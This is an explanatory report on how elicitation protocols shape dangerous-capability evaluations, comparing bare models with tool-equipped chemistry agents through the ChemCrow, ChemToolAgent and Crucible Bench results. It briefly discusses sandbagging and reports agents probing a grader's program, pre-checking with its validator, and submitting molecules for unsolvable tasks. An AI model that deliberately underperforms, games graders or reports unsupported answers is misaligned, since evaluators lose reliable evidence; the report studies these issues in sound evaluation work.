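# Bare Models and Tool-Equipped Agents in Dangerous-Capability Evaluation, with Hazardous Chemistry as the Main Case

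## What an elicitation protocol is and why these tests need one

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help cause severe harm, such as through large cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons, regardless of what the model would do by default. Developers and governments rely on the results to decide how to guard a model or whether to release it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that called for research on such tests in early 2025, points to "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees in advance to take certain steps, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a given capability threshold.

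Evaluators cannot test the harmful act itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skill, and compare performance on them with the threshold. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an evaluator checks whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on biological weapons, instead of watching the amateur try to build one with the model's help. The paper also notes that these tests vary considerably in form, including in how far the model may use tools.

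That variation goes back to the start of the field. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, lists among its predecessors both WMDP, a set of questions that measures hazardous knowledge, and evaluations that give models realistic autonomous tasks. Autonomous tasks require a model that can act as well as answer questions, so the two kinds of evaluation test different things.

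A bare model is a language model that answers from its own weights (the numbers set by training) and its own reasoning, with no external tools. A tool is external software that a model can call, such as web search, a Python interpreter or a program that predicts the outcome of a chemical reaction. A language model only produces text, so a separate program called the scaffold (or "harness" in some sources) has to read that text, run the tool it names and return the result. A tool-equipped agent is the model, its tools and its scaffold, tested as one system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, states that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

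A bare model has no tools, but it may still reason for many pages before it answers or take a hundred attempts at the same question, and evaluators may have trained it further for the test. Bare tests can therefore be strong or weak.

### One agent loop, step by step

Tool-equipped agents usually follow the pattern proposed in *ReAct* (2022), in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) applied this pattern to chemistry in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. Their agent, ChemCrow, gave GPT-4 eighteen tools. Suppose a user asks such an agent for the molecular weight of ethanol.

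1. The scaffold gives the model the question together with a list of tools: their names, what each is for, and what input each expects.
2. The model writes a "thought", a note on where the task stands. Here it might write that it needs the structure of the molecule before it can get the weight.
3. The model writes the name of a tool, Name2SMILES, and an input, "ethanol". Text generation then pauses.
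4. The scaffold runs the tool, which looks the name up in chemical databases and returns CCO. This is SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text: two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogens left implicit.
5. The scaffold adds CCO to the model's text as an "observation", and the model writes its next thought: it has the structure and can now ask for the weight.
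6. The model calls a second tool, SMILES2Weight, with the input CCO. A standard chemistry library computes the value, about 46 grams per mole, and the scaffold returns it.
7. The model judges that it has what it needs and gives the answer.

The model here chose two tools, called them in the right order, passed the first tool's output to the second, and stopped at the right point. It did no arithmetic and recalled almost no chemistry. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which describes a successor to ChemCrow with 29 tools, splits tool use into reasoning (what to do next) and grounding (which tool to call, with what input). Errors can arise in either part or in the tool itself.

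A bare model can write thoughts too. But as *ReAct* explains, a thought doesn't affect anything outside the model or bring back an observation, so a bare model can check its work only against its own text. This hardly matters for ethanol, since the model has surely seen the number in training. It matters more for a long systematic name that appears nowhere on the web. Bran and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably turn such names into structures, or even multiply two five-digit numbers. Models have improved greatly since then, so how much a tool adds needs to be measured again for each model.

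### What a protocol fixes

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government body that tests advanced models, lists among its techniques better prompts, external tools, picking the best of several answers, and agent scaffolds. An elicitation protocol is the full set of choices under which evaluators test a model:

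- The prompt: how it words the task, whether it includes worked examples, whether it tells the model to plan.
- Sampling, meaning how random the model's output is, how many attempts it gets and which attempt counts.
- The tools on offer.
- The scaffold, including what it does when the record of a long task outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once.
- The budget, which limits tokens (the small units of text that models read and write), tool calls, attempts, time or money.
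- The treatment of refusals. Evaluators can score a refusal as a failure, remove its cause and run the task again, or use a version of the model that its developer has trained to help with everything.
- Any fine-tuning, that is, further training on tasks like those in the test or on general skills such as following instructions.
- The grader, which may be a program, another model or a human expert.

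Some of these details, such as the number of attempts, look clerical but can decide the result. Anthropic's guide describes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10% with one attempt and about 65% with ten. The chance that all ten succeed is practically zero. Which number matters depends on the threat. Pass@k is relevant for someone who can recognise a right answer and retry easily, but not for someone who can't tell good output from bad.

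The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. Bran and colleagues asked expert chemists to compare ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools, and the chemists preferred ChemCrow. GPT-4, used as a grader, rated the tool-less answers higher on average, apparently because they were fluent and looked complete. An evaluator relying only on the model grader would have concluded that the tools made the answers worse.

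Published work often leaves these choices out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 records of papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. These are not dangerous-capability evaluations, and developers' own safety reports may well disclose this more often. But the paper argues from its audit that a capability claim that omits the set-up is a claim about only one testing configuration, and this argument applies directly to dangerous-capability evaluations.

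### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Completing a task under any protocol shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails under one protocol might succeed under another. Let *s* be the model's score under a given protocol and *C* the best score it could reach with feasible effort. Luck and cheating aside, *s* cannot exceed *C*, so a high *s* establishes a high *C*. A low *s* supports a rule-out claim (the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability) only if *C* − *s*, called the elicitation gap, is small.

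Better elicitation can raise a model's score greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of software flaw, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and all of them with several. If the danger threshold had been 50%, the model would have fallen below it in the original set-up and above it with the new scaffold. More generally, the AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

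A high score shows that the model can do the proxy task. Whether it also shows a capability for serious harm depends on how closely the proxy resembles the real task, so a high score on an easy quiz isn't enough. In its call, Open Philanthropy asked for tests demanding enough to "rule in" a risk, meaning that strong performance would be compelling evidence that the model can cause serious harm.

Nobody can observe *C*, so evaluators can only look for signs that *s* falls short of it. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI agents, suggested doing this by sorting failures. Some are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. METR says evaluators should fix all of these or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly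 about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, then let any that remain in the actual test stand. METR also describes tradeoffs, such as an agent using one tool too often relative to another, where a fix helps on one task but may hurt on another. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with it. Still, the scheme lets a third party use the transcripts to check evaluators' claims that they tried hard.

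Some gap will remain after all this, and scaffolds keep improving after a model's release. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers might justify that a system is safe, therefore calls for a wide margin between measured ability and the danger threshold. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has such a margin, but a score just under the threshold would not provide one.

### Whose efforts a protocol stands in for

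Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes as commonplace the view that tests can show only a lower bound. Taken literally, this would make every rule-out claim worthless. But Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators need to find only what human attackers could get out of the model, which may be much less than everything the model could do.

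Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or interacting with the model, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in its deployment inputs triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not.

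The human-bounding kind depends on the testers being better than the people they stand in for. Redwood Research imagines a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. That seems right, but as Barnett and Thiergart point out, the comparison is much less convincing for states. They also thought it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 under-elicited the models. The comparison also goes out of date as scaffolds improve, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests.

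Tools mostly concern human-bounding elicitation, because a person decides whether to attach them. Much chemistry software is open source or available over the internet, so a test of the bare model cannot set an upper limit on what someone could achieve by connecting that software. However, Bran and colleagues observed that many experimental chemists lack the computing skills to combine such tools, and the AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing resources. A rule-out claim should therefore specify the adversary it covers, and the protocol should include at least the tools that this adversary could get to work.

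Giving a model more tools does little to solve the generalization-bounding problem. The standard worry with that problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model that does this without tools can also do it with a full set of them.

### Can it, and will it

Evaluators also need to separate capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do by default. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition in which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Redwood Research acknowledges that it has no precise way to separate skills from propensities, but this definition is good enough for most practical purposes. A model that refuses a question hasn't tried to answer it, so the refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer.

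Hazardous-chemistry requests tend to trigger refusals and blocks, so a zero on a test may mean that the model could not do the task, that it would not, or that another part of the system stopped it. ChemCrow, for example, checks requested molecules against lists of chemical weapons and their precursors and halts if it finds a match, so a zero on such a request results from the check. A benchmark that scores all three cases as failures combines them into one number. That number may still be useful to someone who wants to know how the released product behaves, but it can't support a rule-out claim, because a stolen or modified model may come without the refusals and checks.

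Three practical questions follow. How much do tools change what a model can do, and on which tasks? Can one protocol serve every dangerous-capability evaluation? Which tools, if any, should evaluators give a model when testing it on hazardous chemistry, and how should they interpret the scores?

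## Which chemistry tasks tools help: the ChemToolAgent comparison

Tools greatly raised the scores of 2024 models on tasks such as predicting the product of a reaction, but on chemistry exams they helped little and may have done some harm. Most of the evidence comes from *ChemToolAgent*, in which Yu and colleagues tested two models with and without chemistry software on 1,086 questions. Earlier evidence for tools came from much smaller tests, including those of ChemCrow.

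### ChemCrow and its fourteen tasks

ChemCrow's 18 tools include web and literature search, a Python interpreter, programs that look up or compute facts about a molecule, and safety checks. Others predict reactions, plan a synthesis or send it to a robotic laboratory. The agent used these tools to make an insect repellent and three catalysts on a robotic platform run by IBM. The language model's role was to coordinate the tools, and Bran and colleagues note that anyone with access to them could have used them one at a time, probably with the same result.

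Four expert chemists each judged ChemCrow's and bare GPT-4's answers to 14 tasks, and they preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* gives the resulting scores as 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4.

That is a big difference, but the evidence behind it is thin. The comparison used only 14 tasks, and having four people rate the same 14 pairs of answers doesn't make the sample of tasks any larger. The tasks were also meant to test how well a model uses chemistry tools, which favours the system that has them. Bran and colleagues acknowledge implicit bias in the choice of tasks and add that results from closed models are hard to reproduce.

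Even this small test suggested that the benefit of tools depends on the task. GPT-4 beat ChemCrow on some of the easier tasks, such as describing how to make paracetamol, where it could rely on memorised text. The chemists also rated the two systems about equally on quality of reasoning, as expected, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both.

### How Yu and colleagues set up the comparison

Yu and colleagues released their study in November 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They argued that earlier tests were too narrow to show how tools affect performance on chemistry tasks in general. ChemCrow was tested on 14 tasks and Coscientist, an agent that controls remote laboratories, on six. Yu and colleagues call their evaluation the most comprehensive they know of on the topic.

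ChemToolAgent has 29 tools, 16 of them new and the rest taken from ChemCrow. Six of the ChemCrow tools were improved, and some that had stopped working were fixed. The new tools include neural networks that estimate a molecule's properties, such as whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. Another new tool searches PubChem, a large public database of compounds, and has a language model read the entry and return only the part that answers the question. One tool, AiExpert, just puts the question to a language model.

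Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, in three arms: the bare model, the model inside ChemCrow, and the model inside ChemToolAgent. The bare models were instructed to reason step by step, which made them a reasonably strong baseline. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact scores reflect the models of 2024.

The questions are of two kinds. The specialised ones come from SMolInstruct, a benchmark with 14 tasks on molecules and reactions, from which Yu and colleagues drew 50 questions per task, or 700 in all. The other kind resembles exam questions:

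- MMLU-Chemistry has 70 multiple-choice questions, half at high-school level and half at college level.
- SciBench-Chemistry has 223 college-level calculation problems.
- GPQA-Chemistry has 93 difficult multiple-choice questions at graduate level.

On the exam sets, every arm answered each question three times, and the scores are averages over the three runs.

To save money, Yu and colleagues dropped the MMLU-Chemistry questions that every model had answered correctly in a preliminary run, which makes differences in scores look larger. If an agent gets seven fewer questions right than the bare model, the gap is 10 percentage points on a set of 70 questions, but it would be only 5 if the original set had held 140. The filtering doesn't change the direction of the effect, but its size in points applies only to the filtered set.

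### What the tools changed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the 14 specialised tasks and all three exam sets.

| Task | GPT-4o, bare | GPT-4o, ChemCrow | GPT-4o, ChemToolAgent | Claude, bare | Claude, ChemCrow | Claude, ChemToolAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name from SMILES | 0 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| Reaction prediction | 12 | 72 | 78 | 22 | 70 | 80 |
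| Retrosynthesis | 0 | 8 | 42 | 0 | 22 | 42 |
| Molecule from a description | 10 | 34 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 44 |
| Side effects (yes or no) | 44 | 36 | 70 | 62 | 32 | 68 |
| HIV inhibition (yes or no) | 86 | 74 | 94 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| SciBench-Chemistry | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 |

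In reaction prediction, the model is given the starting materials as SMILES and must write the product. In retrosynthesis, it works back one step from a target molecule to starting materials. With GPT-4o, ChemToolAgent raised the score on reaction prediction from 12% to 78% and on retrosynthesis from 0% to 42%. With either underlying model, it also beat the bare model on all 14 specialised tasks.

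The bare models could know something about retrosynthesis and still score zero, because an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded starting materials, and chemists can often make a molecule in more than one way. Bare GPT-4o wrote a valid structure 84% of the time. On a 100-point scale of structural similarity to the recorded answer, it averaged 36, compared with 78 for ChemToolAgent.

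On the exam questions, by contrast, tools lowered most scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 80.5% to 71.0% on MMLU-Chemistry and from 40.5% to 33.8% on GPQA-Chemistry, and Claude's fell by a little over six points on each. On SciBench-Chemistry, GPT-4o's score barely changed, while Claude's rose from 60.7% to 65.9%. Yu and colleagues attribute Claude's gain largely to its frequent use of Python for calculations, which fits the benchmark's numerical problems.

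That exception is easy to miss because the conference version of the study, *Tooling or Not Tooling?* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2025), leaves out SciBench-Chemistry. It reports only the other two exam sets, on which the agent always scored below the bare model in the main comparison.

Yu and colleagues conclude that tools help with specialised tasks and do not reliably help with general questions. More precisely, their results suggest that tools help when one of them is built for the task at hand. ChemCrow has no good tools for predicting molecular properties, and with GPT-4o it did worse than the bare model on five of the six property tasks, though all six are specialised. ChemToolAgent has predictors for these properties and improved on the bare model on all six. Its tool use also fits this reading. On most specialised tasks it called the tool built for the task, while on MMLU-Chemistry,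 where no such tool existed, it mostly used Python and web search.

### Where the wrong answers came from

A chemistry expert and two doctoral students reviewed the wrong answers that ChemToolAgent gave with GPT-4o on SMolInstruct and MMLU-Chemistry. They sorted the errors into reasoning errors, grounding errors (a badly chosen tool or a malformed input) and errors in the tools themselves.

On SMolInstruct, 101 of 102 errors were tool errors: the agent usually chose the right program and gave it the right input, but the program returned a wrong answer. The other was a grounding error, in which the agent typed the label "SMILES:" in front of a molecule, two tools rejected the input, and the agent accepted a guess from AiExpert instead. The quality of the software therefore limited the agent's performance on these tasks, and its scores come close to those of specialised software with no language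 model.

On MMLU-Chemistry, Yu and colleagues classed 92.2% of 64 errors as reasoning errors and 7.8% as tool errors. Three quarters of all the errors were wrong chemistry or wrong logic. In one question, a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine, and the agent has to say what is left over. It used Python to work out the amounts correctly, 0.0117 moles of rubidium and about 0.0063 moles of bromine. It then calculated that the rubidium would use up 0.00585 moles of bromine and noted that this was less than the amount available. But it concluded that the bromine would run out first, although by its own numbers the rubidium would.

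Yu and colleagues write that the agent appears more prone to such slips than a model without tools. The percentages alone can't show this. A bare model has no tools that could fail, so all its errors are reasoning errors, and the study did not analyse the bare models' mistakes.

A rough count gives the claim some support. Over three runs of 70 questions, bare GPT-4o got about 41 of 210 answers wrong and the agent about 61. (The agent's 64 errors can exceed its 61 wrong answers because one answer may contain two errors, as the rubidium answer does.) Only five of the 64 were tool errors, so bad tool output can directly explain at most a quarter of the 20 additional wrong answers. If the drop in score is real, most of it came from worse reasoning.

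### Two possible explanations

Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the extra mistakes. The first is that tools increase the "cognitive load" on the model. A bare model only has to solve the problem, while an agent also has to choose tools, format their inputs and interpret their outputs. As the text it works from grows, the agent may lose track of the question.

Yu and colleagues reran MMLU-Chemistry with five worked examples in the prompt, and the result fits this explanation. The agent's examples showed step by step how to solve a problem with tools.

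| MMLU-Chemistry | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, bare | 80.5 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o, ChemToolAgent | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Claude, bare | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude, ChemToolAgent | 70.0 | 82.9 |

The examples hardly changed the bare models' scores, but they raised the agent's by 4.7 points with GPT-4o and by 12.9 with Claude, which put the Claude agent above the bare model. Yu and colleagues suggest that the examples may have reduced the overload, but they may also just have shown the agent when a tool is worth calling or how to lay out a solution. Either way, at least part of the apparent harm from tools came from the prompt, which an evaluator can change.

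The second hypothesis is that tool outputs confuse the model, because they are sometimes wrong or conflict with what it already knows. In one question, the agent had to say which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity. A web search returned silicon, and the agent repeated that result, but the correct answer was calcium.

In another case, the source of the error is less clear. The question asked whether the drug paricalcitol was "classified as a hazardous substance with documented toxicity". A neural network put the probability of toxicity at 7.85%, while a PubChem search returned official hazard classifications, including one for being fatal if swallowed. The agent relied on the PubChem result and answered yes, but the benchmark's answer is no. Yu and colleagues count this as a tool error caused by inconsistent outputs. But the literal answer to the question seems to be yes, so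 the answer key may be wrong.

Some mistakes fit neither explanation neatly. On a question about the symmetry of metal complexes, the agent correctly ruled out option B in its analysis and then chose it. The agent had called no tools, so tool output could not have caused the error. We can't tell whether the agent set-up contributed without the bare model's answers to the same question.

Yu and colleagues did not run an experiment to isolate either hypothesis, but two fairly simple ones would help. In the first, an evaluator would keep the tool descriptions and the agent's instructions but disable the tools. If the score stayed low, tool outputs could not be the cause. In the second, the evaluator would correct every wrong output before the model sees it. If the loss then disappeared, confusing outputs would be the better explanation. Both causes could also contribute.

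### How strong the evidence is

With 50 to 223 questions per test, chance can move a score by several points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error of a score measures how far the score would typically vary from one sample to another. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

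Take MMLU-Chemistry with GPT-4o. The bare score of 80.5% on 70 questions has a standard error of √(0.805 × 0.195 / 70), or 4.7 points. The agent's 71.0% has one of 5.4 points. Together they give √(4.7² + 5.4²), about 7.2 points. The loss of 9.5 points is therefore only 1.3 standard errors. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

| Comparison | Change in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
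| Reaction prediction, GPT-4o, bare to ChemToolAgent | +66 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Retrosynthesis, GPT-4o, bare to ChemToolAgent | +42 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| MMLU-Chemistry, GPT-4o, bare to ChemToolAgent | −9.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Chemistry, GPT-4o, bare to ChemToolAgent | −6.7 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| SciBench-Chemistry, Claude, bare to ChemToolAgent | +5.2 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Chemistry, GPT-4o, bare to ChemCrow | −37.2 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
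| MMLU-Chemistry, GPT-4o, ChemCrow to ChemToolAgent | +27.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 |

The gains on reaction prediction and retrosynthesis are far too large to be luck. The formula gives a score of 0 out of 50 a standard error of zero, which is too low because the true rate could be as high as about 6%, but even then the gain would be very large. The exam losses with ChemToolAgent, however, could easily be noise on this calculation, and so could Claude's gain on SciBench-Chemistry.

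ChemToolAgent scored lower than its bare model in five of the six exam comparisons, which is weak evidence that tools hurt exam performance. If each comparison were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would favor the bare model about 11% of the time. These comparisons share questions and tools, so they provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

However, the calculation probably understates the evidence for the losses, because it ignores the three runs per question, which average out some of the randomness in a model's answers. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is evenly spread, three runs cut the variance to five ninths of its single-run value. If that held here, the ratios for GPT-4o would rise to about 1.8 on MMLU-Chemistry and 1.3 on GPQA-Chemistry, both still below 1.96.

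The calculation also treats the two arms as if they had answered different questions, although they answered the same ones. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error from those differences. This reduces the variance of the overall difference if both arms tend to get the same questions wrong, which seems likely when both use the same model.

The agent's loss on MMLU-Chemistry amounts to about seven questions out of 70, and only question-by-question results can show how easily chance could produce it. If the agent failed seven questions that the bare model got right and gained none in return, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, less than 2% of the time. If the agent failed 17 that the bare model got right but got ten right that the bare model failed, chance would do so about a quarter of the time. The published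 averages are the same in both cases.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared models in pairs across many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. By that rule of thumb, the MMLU-Chemistry loss would be just under two standard errors and the GPQA-Chemistry loss about 1.3. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing lowers the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect from 11 points to 8, and that pairing combined with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The published averages do not establish that tools hurt GPT-4o on MMLU-Chemistry, but a paired analysis of all three runs might.

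The evidence is stronger that a particular set of tools can lower a model's score. With GPT-4o, ChemCrow scored 43.3% on MMLU-Chemistry, 37 points below the bare model, a gap of nearly five standard errors. ChemToolAgent, with the same model and questions, scored 71.0%. Yu and colleagues attribute improvements of this kind to their better tools. For instance, they say ChemCrow's web search often cut off long results and lost critical information. They replaced it with a service that summarises the results.

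Yu and colleagues repaired, improved and added tools at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the repairs. Other differences may also have affected the results. Bran and colleagues had told ChemCrow to prefer tools to its own knowledge because they wanted to demonstrate the tools. If the copy in the later comparison kept that instruction, it would have hurt ChemCrow on an exam that mostly tests knowledge and reasoning. The public version of ChemCrow also has only 12 of the original tools, and it isn't clear how many worked in the comparison. Yu and colleagues mention a reaction predictor that failed with a configuration error, yet ChemCrow scored 72% on reaction prediction, so some version of that tool must have run.

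ChemToolAgent did not beat ChemCrow on every task. With GPT-4o, ChemCrow scored 34% to ChemToolAgent's 28% at producing a molecule from a description, a difference of three questions out of 50. But on MMLU-Chemistry, the gap between GPT-4o's scores with the two toolsets was almost three times as large as ChemToolAgent's measured loss against the bare model. An evaluator who had tried only ChemCrow would have concluded that tools cut GPT-4o's score nearly in half.

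## Tool effects in the models of 2026

Current models still get the large gains from tools that Yu and colleagues measured on specialised chemistry tasks in 2024. It is less clear whether the losses on exam questions persist, because the newest evidence on chemistry comes from a benchmark without exam questions, and the newest exam results are from tests that mostly cover other subjects.

### Crucible Bench

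*Crucible* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 tasks that follow a chemistry project from the design of a molecule to the analysis of the product. The tasks come from 18 published datasets and fall into 12 families. The agent may have to design a molecule that meets a list of constraints, plan a synthesis from purchasable materials, compute the energy of a reaction, identify a compound from its spectra, or turn a written procedure into a structured protocol.

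Each model worked in a simple ReAct loop. The benchmark divides 75 chemistry tools among seven environments, each of which also has five general tools for jobs such as running Python, handling files and looking up chemical names. The limit was 10 to 100 tool calls, depending on the task. The agents' code ran offline, so the agents could not look up the answers.

A program then checked the agent's submissions. It accepted a reaction energy only if it was within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the reference, and a designed molecule only if it passed every check. This is stricter than confirming that the software ran, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a calculation can finish normally and return a plausible energy for a molecule in the wrong electronic state.

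The 14 models include several from the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, along with Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-oss. They include no flagship models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

### The same tasks with the tools switched off

Liu and colleagues reran every model on the same tasks with all tool calls disabled. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.302 to 0.545 with tools and from 0.129 to 0.242 without. The table lists nine of the 14 models.

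| Model | Bare | With tools | Gain | Rank, bare | Rank, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 | 5 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.242 | 0.531 | 0.289 | 1 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.195 | 0.509 | 0.314 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 | 8 | 11 |
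| Ling-3.0-Flash | 0.183 | 0.380 | 0.197 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.153 | 12 | 13 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.154 | 13 | 14 |

Every model at least doubled its score. These gains are too large to be due to chance. Even the smallest is more than eight standard errors by the formula from Miller used above for the 2024 results.

Bare models do badly on some of these tasks because they have to estimate the answer from general chemical reasoning instead of calculating it. MiMo-V2.6-Flash did the same in one of the energy calculations, after it used up its computing time before any calculation had finished. It estimated +7.0 kilocalories per mole, but the reference value was −4.8.

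Liu and colleagues observe that models which score higher with tools also tend to gain more from them. This is partly arithmetic, because a model's score with tools is its bare score plus its gain. Across the 14 models, the correlation between gain and score with tools is 0.94, but the correlation between gain and bare score is only 0.57. Models that know more chemistry therefore seem to gain more from the tools, but the link is much weaker than the 0.94 correlation suggests.

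Gemma-4-26B-A4B is the clearest exception. It came last without tools and ninth with them. On reaction energies it ranked behind only the larger Gemma-4-31B, and on reaction barriers the two tied for first. GPT-oss-120b scored well above it without tools and slightly below it with them. An evaluator who used a bare test to choose which models to test fully with tools would have dropped Gemma-4-26B-A4B first.

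### What the overall scores leave open

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents can use chemistry software, so they chose tasks that call for it. In molecular dynamics, which simulates how molecules move, they kept a task only if a reference solution earned full credit in their software environment. Tools were therefore likely to produce a large gain on these tasks, and the size of that gain does not carry over to chemistry in general.

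A bare model can earn almost nothing on two of the task families, whatever it knows. In the optimisation family, the agent searches for good reaction conditions by choosing experiments whose results come from published data, and conditions it has not tested score 0. The molecular-dynamics family requires output files from a simulation. But the two families together contain only 70 tasks and contribute about 0.026 to GLM-5.3's overall score with tools, which is less than a tenth of its gain.

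Input files could matter more. Many tasks supply data, such as an X-ray diffraction pattern, in files that an agent opens by calling a tool. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they pasted the contents into the prompt for the bare run. If they didn't, part of the measured gain comes from the agent being able to read the whole question.

Agents could also use some tools to learn how the grader worked. One design task used a particular program's names for chemical groups, and two of these names mean the opposite of what a chemist would expect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran that program on a few simple molecules, learned what the names meant, and built a molecule that passed. A bare model with the same knowledge of chemistry would probably have failed. In retrosynthesis, agents could check their routes with the grader's validator before submitting them.

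The rerun disabled both Python and the chemistry software, so it doesn't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues also report scores by task family only for the runs with tools, so the effect of tools on each family can't be calculated. In 2024, tools helped when one of them fitted the task and otherwise did little or seemed to do harm. The same could be true in Crucible Bench without being visible in the overall scores. Yield prediction, for which the agents had no suitable tool, makes up only 50 of the 1,078 tasks, so if tools had lowered a model's score there by 0.10, its overall score would have fallen by less than 0.005.

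### Errors that the tools did not prevent

In the yield-prediction tasks, the agent sees the exact conditions of a reaction and has to predict its yield, the percentage of the possible product that it gave. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. Answering 83% every time would score 0.26. The best model, GPT-oss-20b, also scored 0.26, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.18. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because 83% is the best constant for this particular set and nobody could have known that in advance, but a constant answer should still be very easy to beat.

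With every model, the agent's average prediction was higher than the average measured yield. For reactions that had yielded less than 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield. For one of these reactions, GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might poison the catalyst, dismissed the idea as "speculative" and predicted 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. For another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made seven tool calls, including searches of the machine for a yield model or data file, but none returned anything about yield. It then guessed 88%, and the measured yield was 1%.

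Prior beliefs also hurt the agents' results when they could run experiments. The optimisation score is (*y* − *r*)/(*m* − *r*), where *y* is the best yield the agent found, *m* is the best available, and *r* is the best yield expected from random search with the same number of experiments. Yields below *r* score 0. In one task, the ingredients GLM-5.3-Flash could vary included the base. It rejected one base after a single comparison and used another in its remaining 13 experiments. Its best yield was 49.2%, below the 52.5% expected from random search, so it scored 0. The four best conditions in the data all used the rejected base. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranks twelfth overall, had the highest score in this family of tasks, 0.464. On one group of these tasks, the three best models overall started with fashionable ingredients and rarely tried an older one that worked better on average in most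 cases.

Agents also acted against the results of their own checks. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a compound with a given molecular formula. A tool reported that the agent's preferred candidate had a different formula, but the agent still ranked it first, ahead of a candidate with the right formula. Seven design tasks had no solution, and the correct response was to say so. The agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied".

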